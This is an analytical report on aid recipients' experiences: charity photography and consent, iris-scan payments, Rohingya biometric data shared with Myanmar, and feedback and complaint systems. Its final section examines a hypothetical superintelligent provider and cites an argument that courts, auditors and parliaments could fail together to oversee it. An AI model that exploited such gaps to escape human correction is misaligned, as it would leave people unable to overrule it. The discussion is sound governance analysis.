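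Almost everyone remembered signing a consent form, but outside Britain most had only a vague idea of why the charity wanted the pictures. British participants could describe the explanations in detail. Some people may have forgotten, since as much as two years had passed, but that doesn't easily account for the difference between countries. In Britain, the same member of staff generally dealt with a family before, during and after the filming, and nobody needed a translator. In the other countries, the photographers often came from overseas.

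### Never seeing the result

Of the 44 people outside Britain who had appeared in the material, only one had received a copy of a photograph. "We expected to see what they filmed," said Reem, a Syrian mother who had cooked lunch for the crew. Habiba, in Bangladesh, asked for her pictures and never got them, though staff had promised to send them. In Britain, the charity routinely posted families an envelope of photographs.

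People who never see a picture also cannot object to it. Mustafa, a father in Zaatari, worried that his family's photographs might make refugees look like beggars or terrorists. When the researchers finally showed people the finished material, most were pleased, and some who had been anxious were relieved. (They had also just received a free picture of their children.)

Several women in Zaatari were more worried about their neighbours seeing their photographs than about strangers abroad seeing them. UNICEF had arranged an exhibition of large portraits on the camp's walls, and the women feared that theirs would go up too. One woman's husband was angry even though she had covered her face. Reem had understood that only foreign channels would show her film, but people in Syria told her they had seen her on television. Her family feared that the Syrian government might arrest them if they went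 back. After some of the women objected to the use of their individual portraits, Save the Children removed several from its image database.

### Wanting their need shown, but not only their need

People who dislike being shown as helpless may still want donors to know how badly off they are. Women in Niger said that children's suffering "should be shown so that those who can help will help". Reem thought her film should have included the long walk to fetch water. But people also wanted to see solutions and resilience, and Syrians wanted donors to know about the good lives they had left behind.

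Radi-Aid, a Norwegian campaign group, found similar preferences when it asked people in six African countries about pictures from the campaigns of Oxfam, UNICEF, Save the Children and other charities. According to The Japan Times (2018), most thought the pictures were accurate, but they wanted to see more older people, more racial diversity and more of the good things in their lives. SAIH's *Which Image Do You Prefer?* (2018) reports that they also asked for pictures of parents, local doctors and development workers, and for stories that gave the people shown an identity and some agency. These answers are consistent, because an accurate picture can still mislead if charities rarely publish any other kind.

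Photographs can also reflect badly on people who aren't in them. In a 2010 Save the Children study, Somali refugees in Kenya objected to photographs of their children alone because they feared that others in the community would think the family could not look after the children.

People in Britain worried about the shame of looking poor, and one contributor, Mel, had experienced it. After she appeared in a television news feature, strangers wrote online that she could not be poor because she was fat. The feature had not mentioned that her depression medication made her gain weight.

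Of the television adverts participants saw, the British ones about child poverty used actors, but the ones about poverty overseas showed real families. British participants asked why. Some guessed that people overseas were less likely to see the adverts or recognise anyone in them, but Reem's experience shows that this assumption is risky.

Charities mainly defend pictures of suffering by saying that they bring in money. In the 2010 research, small signs that people were coping put some British viewers off donating. One complained that the people in a picture were "not starving enough". If donors generally react like this, the balanced pictures that recipients prefer could reduce the aid they receive.

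### A fundraising leaflet from Kibera

In *Who Owns the Story?*, Crombie and Girling (2022) tested this fear with real donations. They worked with Amref, a health charity based in Nairobi, and four community health workers from Kibera. In March 2021 the health workers spent five days learning photography, taking pictures and designing a leaflet each. Everyone involved in the project voted on which leaflet to send. Two tied, and the health workers' votes broke the tie in favour of Patrick Malachi's, which was about old people who live alone and struggle to reach a clinic.

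Amref made a competing pack with a letter from the chief executive about Covid-19 vaccines, professional photographs of Patrick at work and a request for money. That July, the charity posted the two packs to separate groups of its existing British supporters.

| | Patrick's leaflet | Amref's pack |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who received it | 898 | 896 |
| Gifts | 88 | 110 |
| Share of supporters who gave | 9.8% | 12.3% |
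| Average gift | £76.23 | £55.50 |
| Total raised | £6,708 | £6,105 |
| Raised per supporter | £7.47 | £6.81 |

Patrick's leaflet raised £603 more from fewer people, although it never asked for a gift. The average gift from the same supporters had previously been £47.69, so his was 60% higher. (Crombie and Girling put the increase at 38%, apparently because they divided by the new average instead of the old one.)

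They conclude that the test proves "without doubt" that participants can control the story and still raise as much money. That is too strong, since one unusually generous donor could account for the whole £603. Amref's pack had the higher response rate, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven. The packs differed in subject and layout as well as in who made them. Patrick's subject may have suited the audience, because all seven donors who returned a questionnaire about his leaflet were 55 or older. The people who received the packs already supported Amref, so strangers might respond differently. The test does show that a charity let a participant control the story once and did not lose money.

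The leaflet is also only partly an example of people telling their own story. Patrick was a volunteer health worker, and the old people he photographed did not choose the pictures or the text. He wrote of their "sadness, fatigue and poverty", which a critic might well have disliked in a charity's own leaflet.

Using local photographers may make more difference to how people feel about being photographed. People in Kibera told the health workers that they felt more comfortable with a photographer they knew or who lived nearby. Repha, one of the four health workers, said people there were wary because many NGOs take photographs and never report back. But a local photographer might not have reassured the women in Zaatari, who feared local gossip.

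### AI-generated pictures of poverty

Agencies can now illustrate appeals with AI-generated pictures instead of photographing anyone. In *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*, Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues (2025) warn against "poverty porn 2.0", meaning AI-generated pictures that repeat the old images of suffering. Alenichev said organisations were drawn to them because they were cheap and "you don't need to bother with consent", according to e-mc2.gr's *AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images being used by aid agencies*. The article also attributes their use to American funding cuts. Dozens of such pictures are for sale on stock photo sites, but it is hard to tell how many agencies use them.

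Some critics of AI-generated aid images accept part of the case for them. Health Action International's *Poverty porn and AI* says that saving money could justify using AI during severe cuts, but objects that the campaigns brought back old stereotypes. In *Artificial intelligence, real racism*, an account of a panel discussion, Alenichev says that small organisations turn to AI because they lack money, not out of malice. Reda Sadki, another speaker, collects photographs that immunisation staff take of their own work, but his team also illustrates social media posts with AI. He fears that synthetic pictures will make people doubt the real ones. The Independent's *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped* wants charities to refuse anonymous stock pictures, which it distinguishes from projects in which photographers and campaigners closely supervised the AI.

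Synthetic pictures solve some of the problems that Save the Children's participants described. Nobody has to film a woman like Zara while her son is ill, and no real person risks arrest by the Syrian government for appearing in one. But a synthetic picture could still insult people. Women in the focus groups felt misrepresented by the British adverts, even though these used actors and exposed no real family. One advert showed a child with only toast to eat and no blanket. The women said that this was neglect, and that social services would take such a child into care. A synthetic picture also has no real subject who could point out what is wrong with it, and it would be no use to the Syrians who had a message for the world.

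### Paying with an eye scan

Biometric systems require people to be physically present. In a leaflet for refugees, UNHCR (2022) says that it scans the irises of everyone it registers in Jordan who is over five and has healthy eyes, and that 79 of its operations worldwide use biometrics. At registration, a camera photographs the iris, and software turns the pattern into a code that staff store with the person's record. At a camp supermarket, the refugee looks into a scanner at the checkout. If the software finds a matching code, it deducts the price of the shopping from the refugee's aid account. Refugees can also withdraw cash from a bank machine if their iris scan matches.

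UNHCR once gave Iraqi refugees in Jordan bank cards and PINs, but UNHCR says people lost the cards, forgot the PINs or passed a card on to another family when they moved. With iris scans, refugees have no card to lose or PIN to remember, and the agency can check that nobody registers twice. When WFP extended the system to 76,000 refugees in Zaatari, its director in Jordan called iris payment easier and more secure, according to Biometric Update's *WFP, UNHCR using iris recognition for Syrian refugee food program in Zaatari*.

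The system would also stop shopkeepers from holding refugees' cards as security, as they did in Kalobeyei, but families would lose the credit they got in return. Some of what an agency counts as misuse may be families helping one another. For example, an old man can send his grandson to the shop with a card, but the boy won't pass a scan unless the agency has authorised him too.

Scans can also fail. Two photographs of the same eye are never identical, so engineers must decide how close a match has to be. A stricter standard makes the scanner accept fewer of the wrong people but reject more of the right ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the scanner wrongly rejects one genuine customer in 500. If all 76,000 people in Zaatari scanned their eyes once, it would reject 152 of them. The shop would need another way to serve them, and staff who did not treat a failed scan as attempted fraud.

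Checking for duplicates is harder, because the software compares each newcomer with everyone already on file. If the chance of wrongly matching two different people is *p*, and *N* people are on file, the newcomer's chance of a false match is about *N* × *p*, as long as the result is small. With 800,000 people on file, an error rate of one in a billion per comparison would wrongly flag about one newcomer in 1,250.

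Many of the Syrians in Jordan's Azraq camp, which houses nearly 40,000 people, recognised that paying by iris scan was convenient, but few said they liked it, according to The Star's *In Jordan, refugees scan irises to collect aid. But is it ethical?* (2022). Aid agencies stress convenience, but refugees can find a system convenient without approving of it.

Middle East Eye asked 10 Syrian refugees in Amman about their biometric scans, and none remembered giving consent or being told how their data would be used. The sample is tiny, but an earlier study in the city also found that most Syrians were unsure what the scans were for and who could see the data. UNHCR says that scans are not mandatory, though it rarely makes exceptions.

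IrisGuard supplies the scanners and payment software. One of its directors told Context, the news site that published the original version of the Azraq report, that the company keeps no data on refugees. However, UNHCR still holds the records, and a government may ask for them.

### Rohingya records sent to Myanmar

In June 2018, UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government began registering Rohingya refugees together, taking fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. Each refugee over 12 received a Smart Card, which people needed to get aid and services. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) reports that by early 2021 Bangladesh had sent at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data, to the government the refugees had fled, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return.

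Many refugees had feared this from the start. Some protested in the camps in November 2018. Discussing the agencies' assurances, a refugee later asked researchers, "what if they cheat us and share this data". In September 2018, a UNHCR officer had told listeners to a Rohingya radio show that the card had nothing to do with returning to Myanmar. He said Bangladesh would share limited information about who people were and which village they came from, but did not mention photographs or thumbprints.

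Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and all but one said that the staff who registered them mentioned only the Smart Card and access to aid, not sharing data with Myanmar. After returning to his tent, one man saw that the box on his receipt allowing data sharing with Myanmar was marked "yes", though nobody had asked him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. The one man staff did ask for permission said, "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card."

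UNHCR denies any wrongdoing. It says that staff always asked separately about sharing data with Myanmar, that people could refuse and still get the card, and that the vast majority agreed. It also had a serious reason to want the data shared, since most Rohingya have no papers showing that they come from Myanmar and may never be able to go home without some proof. UNHCR conceded that fuller explanations might have helped in some cases.

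The 24 interviews can't show how often staff failed to ask, because Human Rights Watch evidently spoke mostly to people whom Bangladesh's lists had put in danger. Myanmar had cleared 21 of the 24 for return, compared with about 5% of everyone on the lists. The size of the lists is better evidence. UNHCR did not say how many people refused, but 830,000 names must cover most of the refugees in the camps. Many of those who feared Myanmar would probably have refused if they had understood that they could do so without losing the card, so either few of them knew this or Bangladesh sent their names anyway.

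Bangladesh had not forced any of the Rohingya in the camps back to Myanmar by the time Human Rights Watch published its findings in June 2021, and UNHCR said its monitoring had found no harm. But all 21 people on the cleared lists had left their shelters and hidden in other camps because they were afraid of being sent back.

### When refusing may cost a person aid

In *Iris scanning of refugees is disproportionate and dangerous* (2021), a statement by the digital rights group Access Now, Marwa Fatafta said, "When you have no choice, you can't consent." This is convincing for the man who needed a Smart Card, but it goes too far as a general rule about people in need. Mohamad also depended on aid, and he clearly wanted the world to see his photograph. Deciding for him that he was too poor to consent would take away one of his few choices.

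People in need consent less freely when they believe they will lose something by refusing. For photographs, a charity can largely remove that fear, since it doesn't need a picture of any particular person. It can ask after it has given the aid and make clear that nothing else depends on the answer. Warrington and Crombie recommend leaving time between the request and the filming, and giving people a way to change their minds later. These steps would have helped Zara, who had to decide while her son was ill. They won't stop people from agreeing out of gratitude, as several did. A British project manager sometimes turns down willing people because she thinks they are too vulnerable.

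A biometric check for duplicate registrations works only if nearly everyone is scanned. If people could refuse a scan and still collect aid as usual, anyone who wanted to register twice would refuse. An agency that relies on scans to prevent fraud therefore can't honestly call them a free choice, and a signed consent form adds little. The agency would do better to show that fraud is common enough to justify scanning everyone, and to accept cards from people who can't use a scanner or have good reason to fear one.

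Handing out food in Bangladesh never required sharing refugees' data with Myanmar. Human Rights Watch wants agencies to collect data for returns separately from data for aid, so that refugees can refuse to give data for returns without fearing they will lose aid. Asking separately is especially important because people can't take back this kind of consent, whereas Save the Children could remove the women's portraits from its database when they asked. In *The UN’s refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, Rahman recalls warning in 2017, a year before the joint registration began, that biometric data on the Rohingya would be almost impossible to get rid of once an agency had collected or shared it.

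## Information, complaints and influence over decisions

The Rohingya man who found a "yes" on his registration receipt had formally taken part in a decision about his own data. Agencies promise more than this when they commit to "accountability to affected people", which covers informing recipients, hearing their complaints and giving them influence over decisions. An agency can do much of the first two while still making every decision itself.

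### Latrines instead of classrooms

A community representative in the Central African Republic described telling an NGO that the village needed its school rooms repaired. The NGO built latrines instead, and the villagers were so angry that they chased it away. The account appears in Trumanitarian's podcast episode on *Whose Priorities Count?*, a 2025 report by Ground Truth Solutions.

| | What it would mean in this village | What it costs the NGO |
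|---|---|---|
| Being informed | The NGO says what it will build and when | A little time |
| Being heard | The NGO asks what people need and notes that they want classrooms | A little more time |
| Getting an answer | The NGO explains why it is building latrines anyway | Having to defend its reasons |
| Having power over the decision | The village can refuse the latrines or move the money to the school | Control of the money |

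The villagers told the NGO what they wanted, but they had no say over the money. They could only decide whether the NGO stayed, and making it leave did not get the school repaired.

Aid staff may not have much choice about which requests they can meet. Agencies tend to specialise in one field and can't respond to requests outside it, according to ALNAP's *Accountability & Participation*, a 2018 review by a network of aid organisations and researchers. Donors also often count what an agency produces, so an NGO that has promised latrines may find it hard to deliver classrooms instead.

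Sometimes aid recipients only need to be consulted. In Bangladesh, agencies gave Rohingya women crossing the border kits that included white cloth, which the women did not want to wear because it looked like Muslim burial cloth. Displaced Muslims in the Philippines received canned pork. Around Jalalabad, where women usually stay indoors all day, agencies put up iron shelters that were unbearable in summer, when temperatures reach 40 to 45°C. Mosel and Holloway report all three cases. No agency had a reason to insist on white cloth or pork, so asking a few people beforehand would probably have prevented both mistakes. Asking again would not have helped in the village that wanted classrooms, because the NGO already knew what people wanted.

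People who receive unrestricted cash decide how to spend it, even if nobody from the agency ever speaks to them. But in Shapiro's trial in Kenya, cash recipients felt less able than others to ask the organisation for what they needed.

### Consulted, but without influence

A 2021 survey in the Central African Republic asked the same respondents about nearly all of these steps (Ground Truth Solutions, 2021).

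| | Share |
|---|---|
| Feel informed about aid | 69% |
| Say agencies consulted them | 72% |
| Know how to give feedback or complain | 26% |
| Received a response, among those who complained | 36% |
| Feel that agencies took their opinion into account | 38% |

At least 34% of respondents must have been consulted by agencies but not felt that their opinion counted. That is nearly half of everyone consulted. Complaints worked even less well. If everyone who knew how to complain had done so, and agencies had still answered 36% of complaints, only about 9 people in 100 would have heard back.

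A year later, according to Shea and Sattler, 36% of aid recipients in the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of Congo thought they could influence aid, while 80% and 94%, respectively, thought it was important for their community to have that influence. In Haiti, 14% felt informed about aid, and only 2% said they understood how agencies spent the money, though 94% thought it was important to know. In South Sudan, 47% of people did not know of any way to complain or give feedback, according to IMPACT Initiatives' *Voices from South Sudan*.

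As with the cash recipients in Nigeria, people could feel informed without knowing much about their aid. In the Central African Republic, 75% of people who received cash or vouchers felt informed in 2022, but only 36% knew when their aid would end. Some may have felt informed because they knew the date of the next payment and expected to be told nothing more.

The 2025 findings from Chad seem to conflict. Ground Truth Solutions says the share of people who don't know how to make suggestions or complaints has stayed high since 2018. But in its summary of *Whose Priorities Count?*, Trumanitarian calls Chad a positive exception, where people feel able to give feedback. Both could be true if people don't know the official channels but talk to the staff they meet.

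Consultation became more common during the 2010s. In ALNAP's 2018 survey of 5,000 recipients, 51% said that agencies had consulted them about their needs before a distribution, up from 33% in 2015. But when people got agencies to change something, the change was usually small, such as an item in a food parcel. In surveys in Haiti, Afghanistan and Lebanon at about that time, only one person in nine believed that agencies took their opinions into account. Of 1,170 aid workers ALNAP surveyed, 42% rated recipients' participation as good or excellent, but only 21% said the same of recipients' influence or control over decisions.

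Agencies often decide what people may ask for before they ask them. A UN official told ALNAP that staff did involve people in assessing needs, but added, "Are we allowing for needs to be broadly expressed? No." Standard questions let an agency compare districts, but villagers who want classrooms can't say so on a form about sanitation.

Aid workers more often blamed a lack of time. One said that in an emergency an agency may have three days to draft a whole project. Lack of time is a valid reason in the week after an earthquake, but ALNAP heard it from agencies that had been in the same place for years, where the deadlines came at least partly from donors and head offices. Sattler says the international system spends much of its time discussing change but has "no intention of actually changing". IMPACT Initiatives' *Who Defines Humanitarian Needs?* (2026) finds that the people who make the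 biggest funding decisions still too often sideline what communities say, partly because the main analysis relies on figures such as malnutrition rates.

Those figures also protect people. A nurse who measures every child's arm will find the malnourished children of the village's poorest family, even if a village meeting overlooks them. There is a case for leaving some decisions to people who have that information, provided they explain what they decided.

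### What silence costs

People want explanations even for decisions they can't change. In Sila, a province in eastern Chad, a returnee said aid could take three or four months to arrive, and that people had to collect firewood in the mountains or borrow from traders while they waited. A refugee there complained of "complete silence from the NGOs" since the last distribution. If she knew the next one was three months away, she could borrow less each week or look for work. When food distributions in Lac province stopped abruptly in 2023, people felt abandoned, and they still wanted an explanation two years later.

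Asking people for their views and never coming back can be worse than not asking. A refugee in Lac contrasted NGOs that talked with people or brought donations with those that collected information and disappeared, and said, "We despise the latter." People in Chad did not expect agencies to grant every request, and said they understood that money was short. They wanted to hear what agencies were trying to do and what was stopping them.

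Shea and Sattler found that a feedback system that gave a satisfactory reply would be enough for some recipients, while others wanted to help run the aid. A woman in Somalia was unsure how much say she could expect, because the money belonged to the agencies, but she thought "we should be able to vote on things and make decisions". Interviewees in Haiti were consistently more unhappy than those in Yemen about having no part in decisions. ALNAP suggests that some cultures may value participation more than others. People in Yemen may also have had more urgent things to worry about, or may not have wanted to seem critical.

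### How a complaint gets lost

In 2018, a common grievance among Rohingya refugees was that volunteers stole aid. Suppose a woman in a camp in Bangladesh sees a volunteer taking lentils from the rations and wants to report him.

1. She must know where to complain. The figures from South Sudan and the Central African Republic suggest that this alone would stop many people.
2. She must be able to use the channel. Agencies had put up complaint boxes, but most of the Rohingya could not read. They had also set up hotlines, but refugees could not legally get a SIM card at the time. Many had phones anyway, though calling an agency from an illegal number to accuse someone takes some courage.
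3. She must not be too afraid. Recipients elsewhere kept quiet because they thought complaining could cost them their aid.
4. Someone has to record what she means. Aid workers in Bangladesh told Mosel and Holloway that translation was a serious problem and that staff asked "narrow questions". A clerk with a form about ration sizes might write down that she had received too few lentils.
5. The record has to reach somebody who can discipline the volunteer. An evaluation that Mosel and Holloway cite found that agencies in the camps shared feedback only in limited ways.
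6. That person has to act. The same evaluation found that feedback had little influence on the aid.
7. Someone has to tell her what happened, and the evaluation found that this hardly ever occurred.

If each of the seven steps works four times out of five, only about 21 complaints in 100 reach the end (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). Making any one step perfect raises that to about 26. This may be why agencies can add complaint boxes and hotlines for years without recipients noticing much difference. For a woman who can't write and has no phone, the second step fails every time, however well the others work.

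A different channel can make it easier for people to complain. Research cited by Mosel and Holloway found that the Rohingya preferred talking face to face or speaking into a voice recorder, but people in Somalia made good use of a free Oxfam hotline with a four-digit number. Hotlines can therefore work where people have phones and may legally use them, although heavy use doesn't show that the calls lead to changes.

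In the Central African Republic, 62% of people preferred to give feedback to aid workers in person. That suits someone who wants a different kind of cooking oil, but it is much harder to report a theft that way if the person taking complaints works with the thief. Reporting sexual exploitation would be harder still. A returnee in Kaga Bandoro described how girls got onto an aid list: "They slept with the girls. Only then would they put them on the list." People with a complaint like that need someone outside the distribution team to take it, and may also need a way to raise it without describing it to a stranger. One international NGO in Bangladesh let people use code words or symbols when they came for treatment after sexual violence, and a complaints desk could do the same.

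In the Rohingya camps, BBC Media Action, Internews and Translators without Borders produced a newsletter called *What Matters*, based on conversations in the Rohingya language in which refugees could talk about anything they liked. Several aid workers singled it out as the exception to poor listening in the camps. Agencies learned from it about worries they had not thought to ask about, but the newsletter could not resolve complaints that required action, such as dismissing a volunteer or returning stolen lentils.

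Agencies give too little attention to what happens after someone complains. In its 2018 review, ALNAP found that people had more ways to report problems, but that there had been very little progress on putting things right or punishing anyone. ALNAP's *Crisis-affected populations, accountability and dignity* (2022) found that most systems were still designed to collect feedback rather than provide redress. An agency can record a suggestion about cooking oil and a report of theft in the same database, but the person who reported the theft wants the agency to decide what to do about it.

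### Three times as likely to feel respected

Agencies arguing for feedback systems often cite a finding from the 2018 survey that people who had been able to give feedback were 3.5 times more likely than others to say aid workers had treated them with dignity and respect. For people whom agencies had consulted, the figure was 3.1. When ALNAP repeated the survey for its 2022 review, the figures fell to 2.9 and 2.4.

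ALNAP warns against concluding that feedback systems make people feel respected. A well-run programme probably does many things well at once, such as having polite staff, keeping queues short and taking complaints. People there will say that they could give feedback and that they felt respected, even if the feedback system isn't why they felt that way.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Two programmes have 1,000 recipients each. In the good one, 80% feel respected, and in the bad one, 30% do. Within each programme, being able to give feedback makes no difference to whether people feel respected.

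| | Could give feedback | Of these, felt respected | Could not give feedback | Of these, felt respected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good programme | 800 | 640 (80%) | 200 | 160 (80%) |
| Bad programme | 200 | 60 (30%) | 800 | 240 (30%) |
| Both together | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 1,000 | 400 (40%) |

Someone who looked only at the bottom row would think that feedback raised respect from 40% to 70%. Survey analysts often compare odds instead of percentages. The odds of feeling respected are 700 to 300 in one group and 400 to 600 in the other, so the first is 3.5 times the second. If ALNAP was comparing odds, a mixture of good and bad programmes could by itself produce its headline figure. The gap between 40% and 70% is also smaller than "3.5 times" makes it sound.

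Results from Iraq in the 2018 survey suggest that people can feel respected without being able to give feedback. There, 76% of people said that aid workers treated them with dignity, one of the highest scores in the survey. But only 37% said that agencies had consulted them and 15% that they could give feedback, the lowest scores of all. Even if everyone in that 15% felt respected, so did at least 61 of every 85 other respondents, or about 72%.

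The link could also run the other way, because people who have met a kind aid worker are more likely to think they could complain. Some respondents may be more inclined than others to say yes to an interviewer, out of courtesy or habit. People who reported consultation and feedback were also two to three times more likely to rate the aid as relevant and good. This may well be because asking people what they need improves the aid, but polite respondents or well-run programmes would produce the same pattern.

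Refugees' own accounts give better reason than the statistic does to think that listening makes some difference. Some Rohingya refugees said they felt dignified when aid workers listened to them, and when workers stopped by their shelters to ask how they were. They were describing what had affected them, so their accounts are some evidence of cause, though they can't show how large the effect is. The accounts also describe conversations with a person, which a complaint box doesn't offer.

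### Decisions by text message

In Lebanon, UNHCR told Syrian refugees by text message when their aid would start and stop. One woman objected that the messages did not reach everyone. Others said just receiving a text made them feel undignified, particularly because they thought UNHCR could not understand their situation without seeing it.

After the 2015 earthquakes in Nepal, aid organisations used radio because it was cheap and reached many people, but people there preferred face-to-face communication for information directly relevant to their needs. Recipients in the Central African Republic liked text messages, but those messages gave only a time and a place.

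Aid workers in Lebanon shared some of these worries. They thought mass texting made people feel less respected, and several said they had to choose between reaching many people and keeping in contact with each one. Visits also help staff notice when someone is in danger, which messages about eligibility don't do.

Aid agencies could probably afford to tell people at least the worst news in person. Lebanon had about 976,000 registered refugees, or roughly 195,000 households of five. If one worker could visit eight households a day for 240 days a year, about a hundred workers could visit every household once a year. Visiting only the families about to lose their aid would take fewer. This rough estimate leaves out cars, training and the difficulty of finding people.

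A visit is useful only if the worker can act on what she finds. If she can't change the formula's result, the visit makes the refusal kinder but perhaps also misleading, because the family will think that what they show her matters. She should at least be able to correct errors in their record or send the case to someone who can review it.

Talking to aid staff in person can also be humiliating. A local NGO worker told ALNAP that some people find it "humiliating" when staff come to their houses to ask about their expenses, their debts and how often they eat meat. An elderly woman in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, complained that such surveys covered what people ate and how they lived but never asked what they really needed. Her complaint suggests that a visit feels more like an inspection when the visitor wants facts for a form and isn't interested in what the family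 thinks.

A chatbot falls somewhere between a text message and a visit. Unlike a text, it can reply to questions, and if it understands speech, it might suit people who can't read, such as the many Rohingya who liked voice recorders. In the Central African Republic, where nearly two-thirds of complaints got no response, people might welcome a system that at least replied to everyone. But if the chatbot can only repeat the eligibility rule, a family refused aid may learn nothing new.

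The Syrians were talking about text messages, so their comments are only indirect evidence of how people would feel about chatbots. Their main objection still applies, because a chatbot can't visit their home and has only the record and what they type to work from. It could partly address the objection by letting them correct the record or by passing them to a person with the authority to reconsider. Price (2018) found in *Improving Beneficiary Feedback Mechanisms for Refugees* that aid agencies commonly used digital tools by then, but that there was little evidence on how these affected relations with recipients. People's reactions probably depend largely on what the chatbot replaces. Someone whose calls used to go unanswered may be glad of it, but someone who used to get visits may feel that the agency has stopped caring.

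### When recipients make the decisions

Some agencies have gone further and let recipients decide. ALNAP found a few that gave grants to community groups and let them lead, but people in the sector described these efforts as "pilots" or "islands" that did not spread. The best-known current example is Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, volunteer-run neighbourhood groups that use very local cash transfers to adapt quickly to what people need. Sophie Tolstrup of Ground Truth Solutions told Trumanitarian that such groups have been stepping up and organising as official aid shrinks.

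People in Sudan are very negative about the fairness of official aid, and people often find community networks more relevant and emotionally resonant, according to the summary of the Trumanitarian podcast. Both points fit the idea that people prefer aid they control. But the podcast gives no comparable score for how fair people think the Emergency Response Rooms are, and the rumours about the food parcels in Alexandra suggest that closeness alone doesn't guarantee trust.

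Aid can work better when local people influence its rules. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the first instructions for safe burials were so rigid that people could not follow them, and responders had to rework them with local religious and community leaders. ALNAP concludes that the earlier approach, which treated people's behaviour as the problem, cost lives. The leaders knew things the outside experts did not, and the experts had a strong reason to listen because people who ignored the instructions spread the disease.

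Recipients rarely have that kind of leverage. Leaders in Dzaleka camp firmly rejected WFP's plan to select households, but WFP went ahead two months later. The discussions in Chad in 2025 went further than most consultations because representatives of refugees and local residents met aid organisations to agree on priorities and write action plans. Some participants travelled up to three days to attend the final session. But the organisations still controlled the money, and Ground Truth Solutions warned that recommendations without follow-up would cause frustration and mistrust. Whether people in Chad gained any power depends on whether the organisations acted on the plans.

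The discussions also showed what can go wrong if agencies let a community's existing representatives make the decisions. A refugee in Ouaddaï province said that if you have no *boulama*, an influential person to represent you, "no one helps you". Another wanted organisations to work from refugees' own statements rather than camp managers' statements. A third, in Wadi Fira, said that intermediaries did not pass on messages accurately. In the Central African Republic, only about half of the people surveyed in 2021 felt that community leaders shared information about aid with them. If an agency gave such leaders the budget, other people in the community might have no more power than before. They would also find it harder to complain about a leader than about a foreign NGO, because the leader would still live among them.

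People in Sila and Wadi Fira, in Chad, suggested joint committees of refugees, displaced people and local residents. Some of these committees would reserve places for women and young people. A woman elsewhere in Chad wanted separate leaders for the young, the old, women and men, each appointed to attend every meeting. This would make it harder for one man to control the aid, but would take up much more of people's time. Nobody has shown how well these committees would work.

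Even an honest committee can neglect a minority. A refugee in the Wadi Fira camps said a household needed at least five people to get a shelter, so people who had lost their families while fleeing Sudan were sleeping outside. Large families might vote to keep that rule. Another refugee proposed a hangar for 50 people to keep everyone out of the rain while the agencies looked for more shelters. The idea is sensible and takes the shortage into account, but someone with a budget still has to agree to build the hangar.

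A committee that controls a budget also takes on the duties that people now expect of agencies. Its neighbours will want to know how much money came in, and the woman without a shelter will want someone to hear her case and explain the decision. If they can complain only to the committee, they are in much the same position as the Rohingya woman who had to report a volunteer to his colleagues. A donor could require the committee to publish its accounts and pay for an outsider to hear appeals, while still letting the committee decide whether to build latrines or repair classrooms.

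## Which findings carry over to provision by a superintelligence

A donor can make a village committee publish its accounts because the donor holds the money and can read the accounts. People might have neither advantage over a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task.

Suppose a superintelligence ran the farms, factories and deliveries, and could give everyone food, housing and medicine. How recipients would fare depends a lot on whether humans can overrule it. If they can't, it is an unchecked provider. It may be kind and ask people what they want, but nobody can stop it from moving a family to another house. A law-bound provider works under laws that people can change. A court can order it to leave the family alone, and a parliament can end its control of housing.

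No study has observed either kind of provider, because neither exists. The nearest evidence comes from people who received aid from human organisations and from experiments with existing AI systems. We can apply this evidence most safely where recipients explained why something hurt, because we can then ask whether the reason would still hold.

The law-bound case is also more fragile than it sounds. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government tacitly assume that rulers and ruled are roughly equal in intelligence. Rost tests an imagined superintelligent authority with a limited mandate against six requirements, such as accountability and the possibility of shutting it down, and finds structural failures on four. Better institutions might solve two of these, by limiting what the authority may do and keeping the system working under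 stress. It is harder to give citizens reasons they can follow and to protect them from a power they can never match, which are the other two.

A parliament may have the legal right to change how the provider allocates houses, but it can't use that right if only the provider can work out that the present allocation is unfair. Rost adds that separate checks start to fail together, because they all depend on the same ability to understand what the provider is doing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a court, an auditor and a parliamentary committee each catch 80% of unjust decisions. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.8% of unjust decisions get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but if they rely on the same experts and miss the same cases, 20% do.

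So "law-bound" should mean that people can use the law in practice. Where they can't, they have an unchecked provider with better paperwork.

### Seven causes of complaint

Most of recipients' complaints stem from seven causes, which a highly capable provider with plenty to give would affect in different ways.

| Cause | A complaint it explains | Effect of capable, abundant provision | What this assumes |
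|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | A family loses its aid because the money ran out | Removes most of it | The provider shares what it produces |
| Ignorance of needs | Men receive skirts | Removes it | People let the provider learn how they live |
| Staff conduct | Workers insult or beat people in the queue | Removes it | No human middlemen control access to the aid |
| An audience | Neighbours see who lines up | Removes most of it | Everyone receives aid, and in private |
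| Hidden rules | A family never learns why an agency refused it | Could remove it or worsen it | People can understand the explanation and check that it is true |
| No recourse | Nobody answers a complaint | Removes it if the provider is law-bound, worsens it if unchecked | People can use the law in practice |
| Lost self-reliance | A father cannot feed his children by his own work | Leaves it or worsens it | Earning mattered for more than the money |

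Abundance would do a lot of good. In Lebanon, UNHCR had too little cash for most eligible Syrian families, so it used a formula to choose among them. If there had been enough for everyone, it wouldn't have needed one. Neighbours would have had little to envy, and nobody would queue at dawn for fear that the store might be empty by noon. But some things would stay scarce. South Sudanese refugees wanted farmland, and displaced Filipinos wanted to rebuild Marawi. Even a superintelligence that could build a new town couldn't give two families the same field, so someone would still have to decide who gets it.

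A provider would have to watch people closely or keep very full records to know, without asking, that a Rohingya woman won't wear white cloth or that a neighbour's van no longer runs. Refugees' fingerprints and photographs have already reached the government they fled, and the provider's records would be far more intimate.

A superintelligence would presumably not demand bribes, but people might still control access to its aid. When WFP stopped controlling what some families in Kalobeyei could buy, shopkeepers holding the families' bank cards controlled it instead. A local strongman could similarly control what a superintelligence delivers, unless the superintelligence or the police stopped him.

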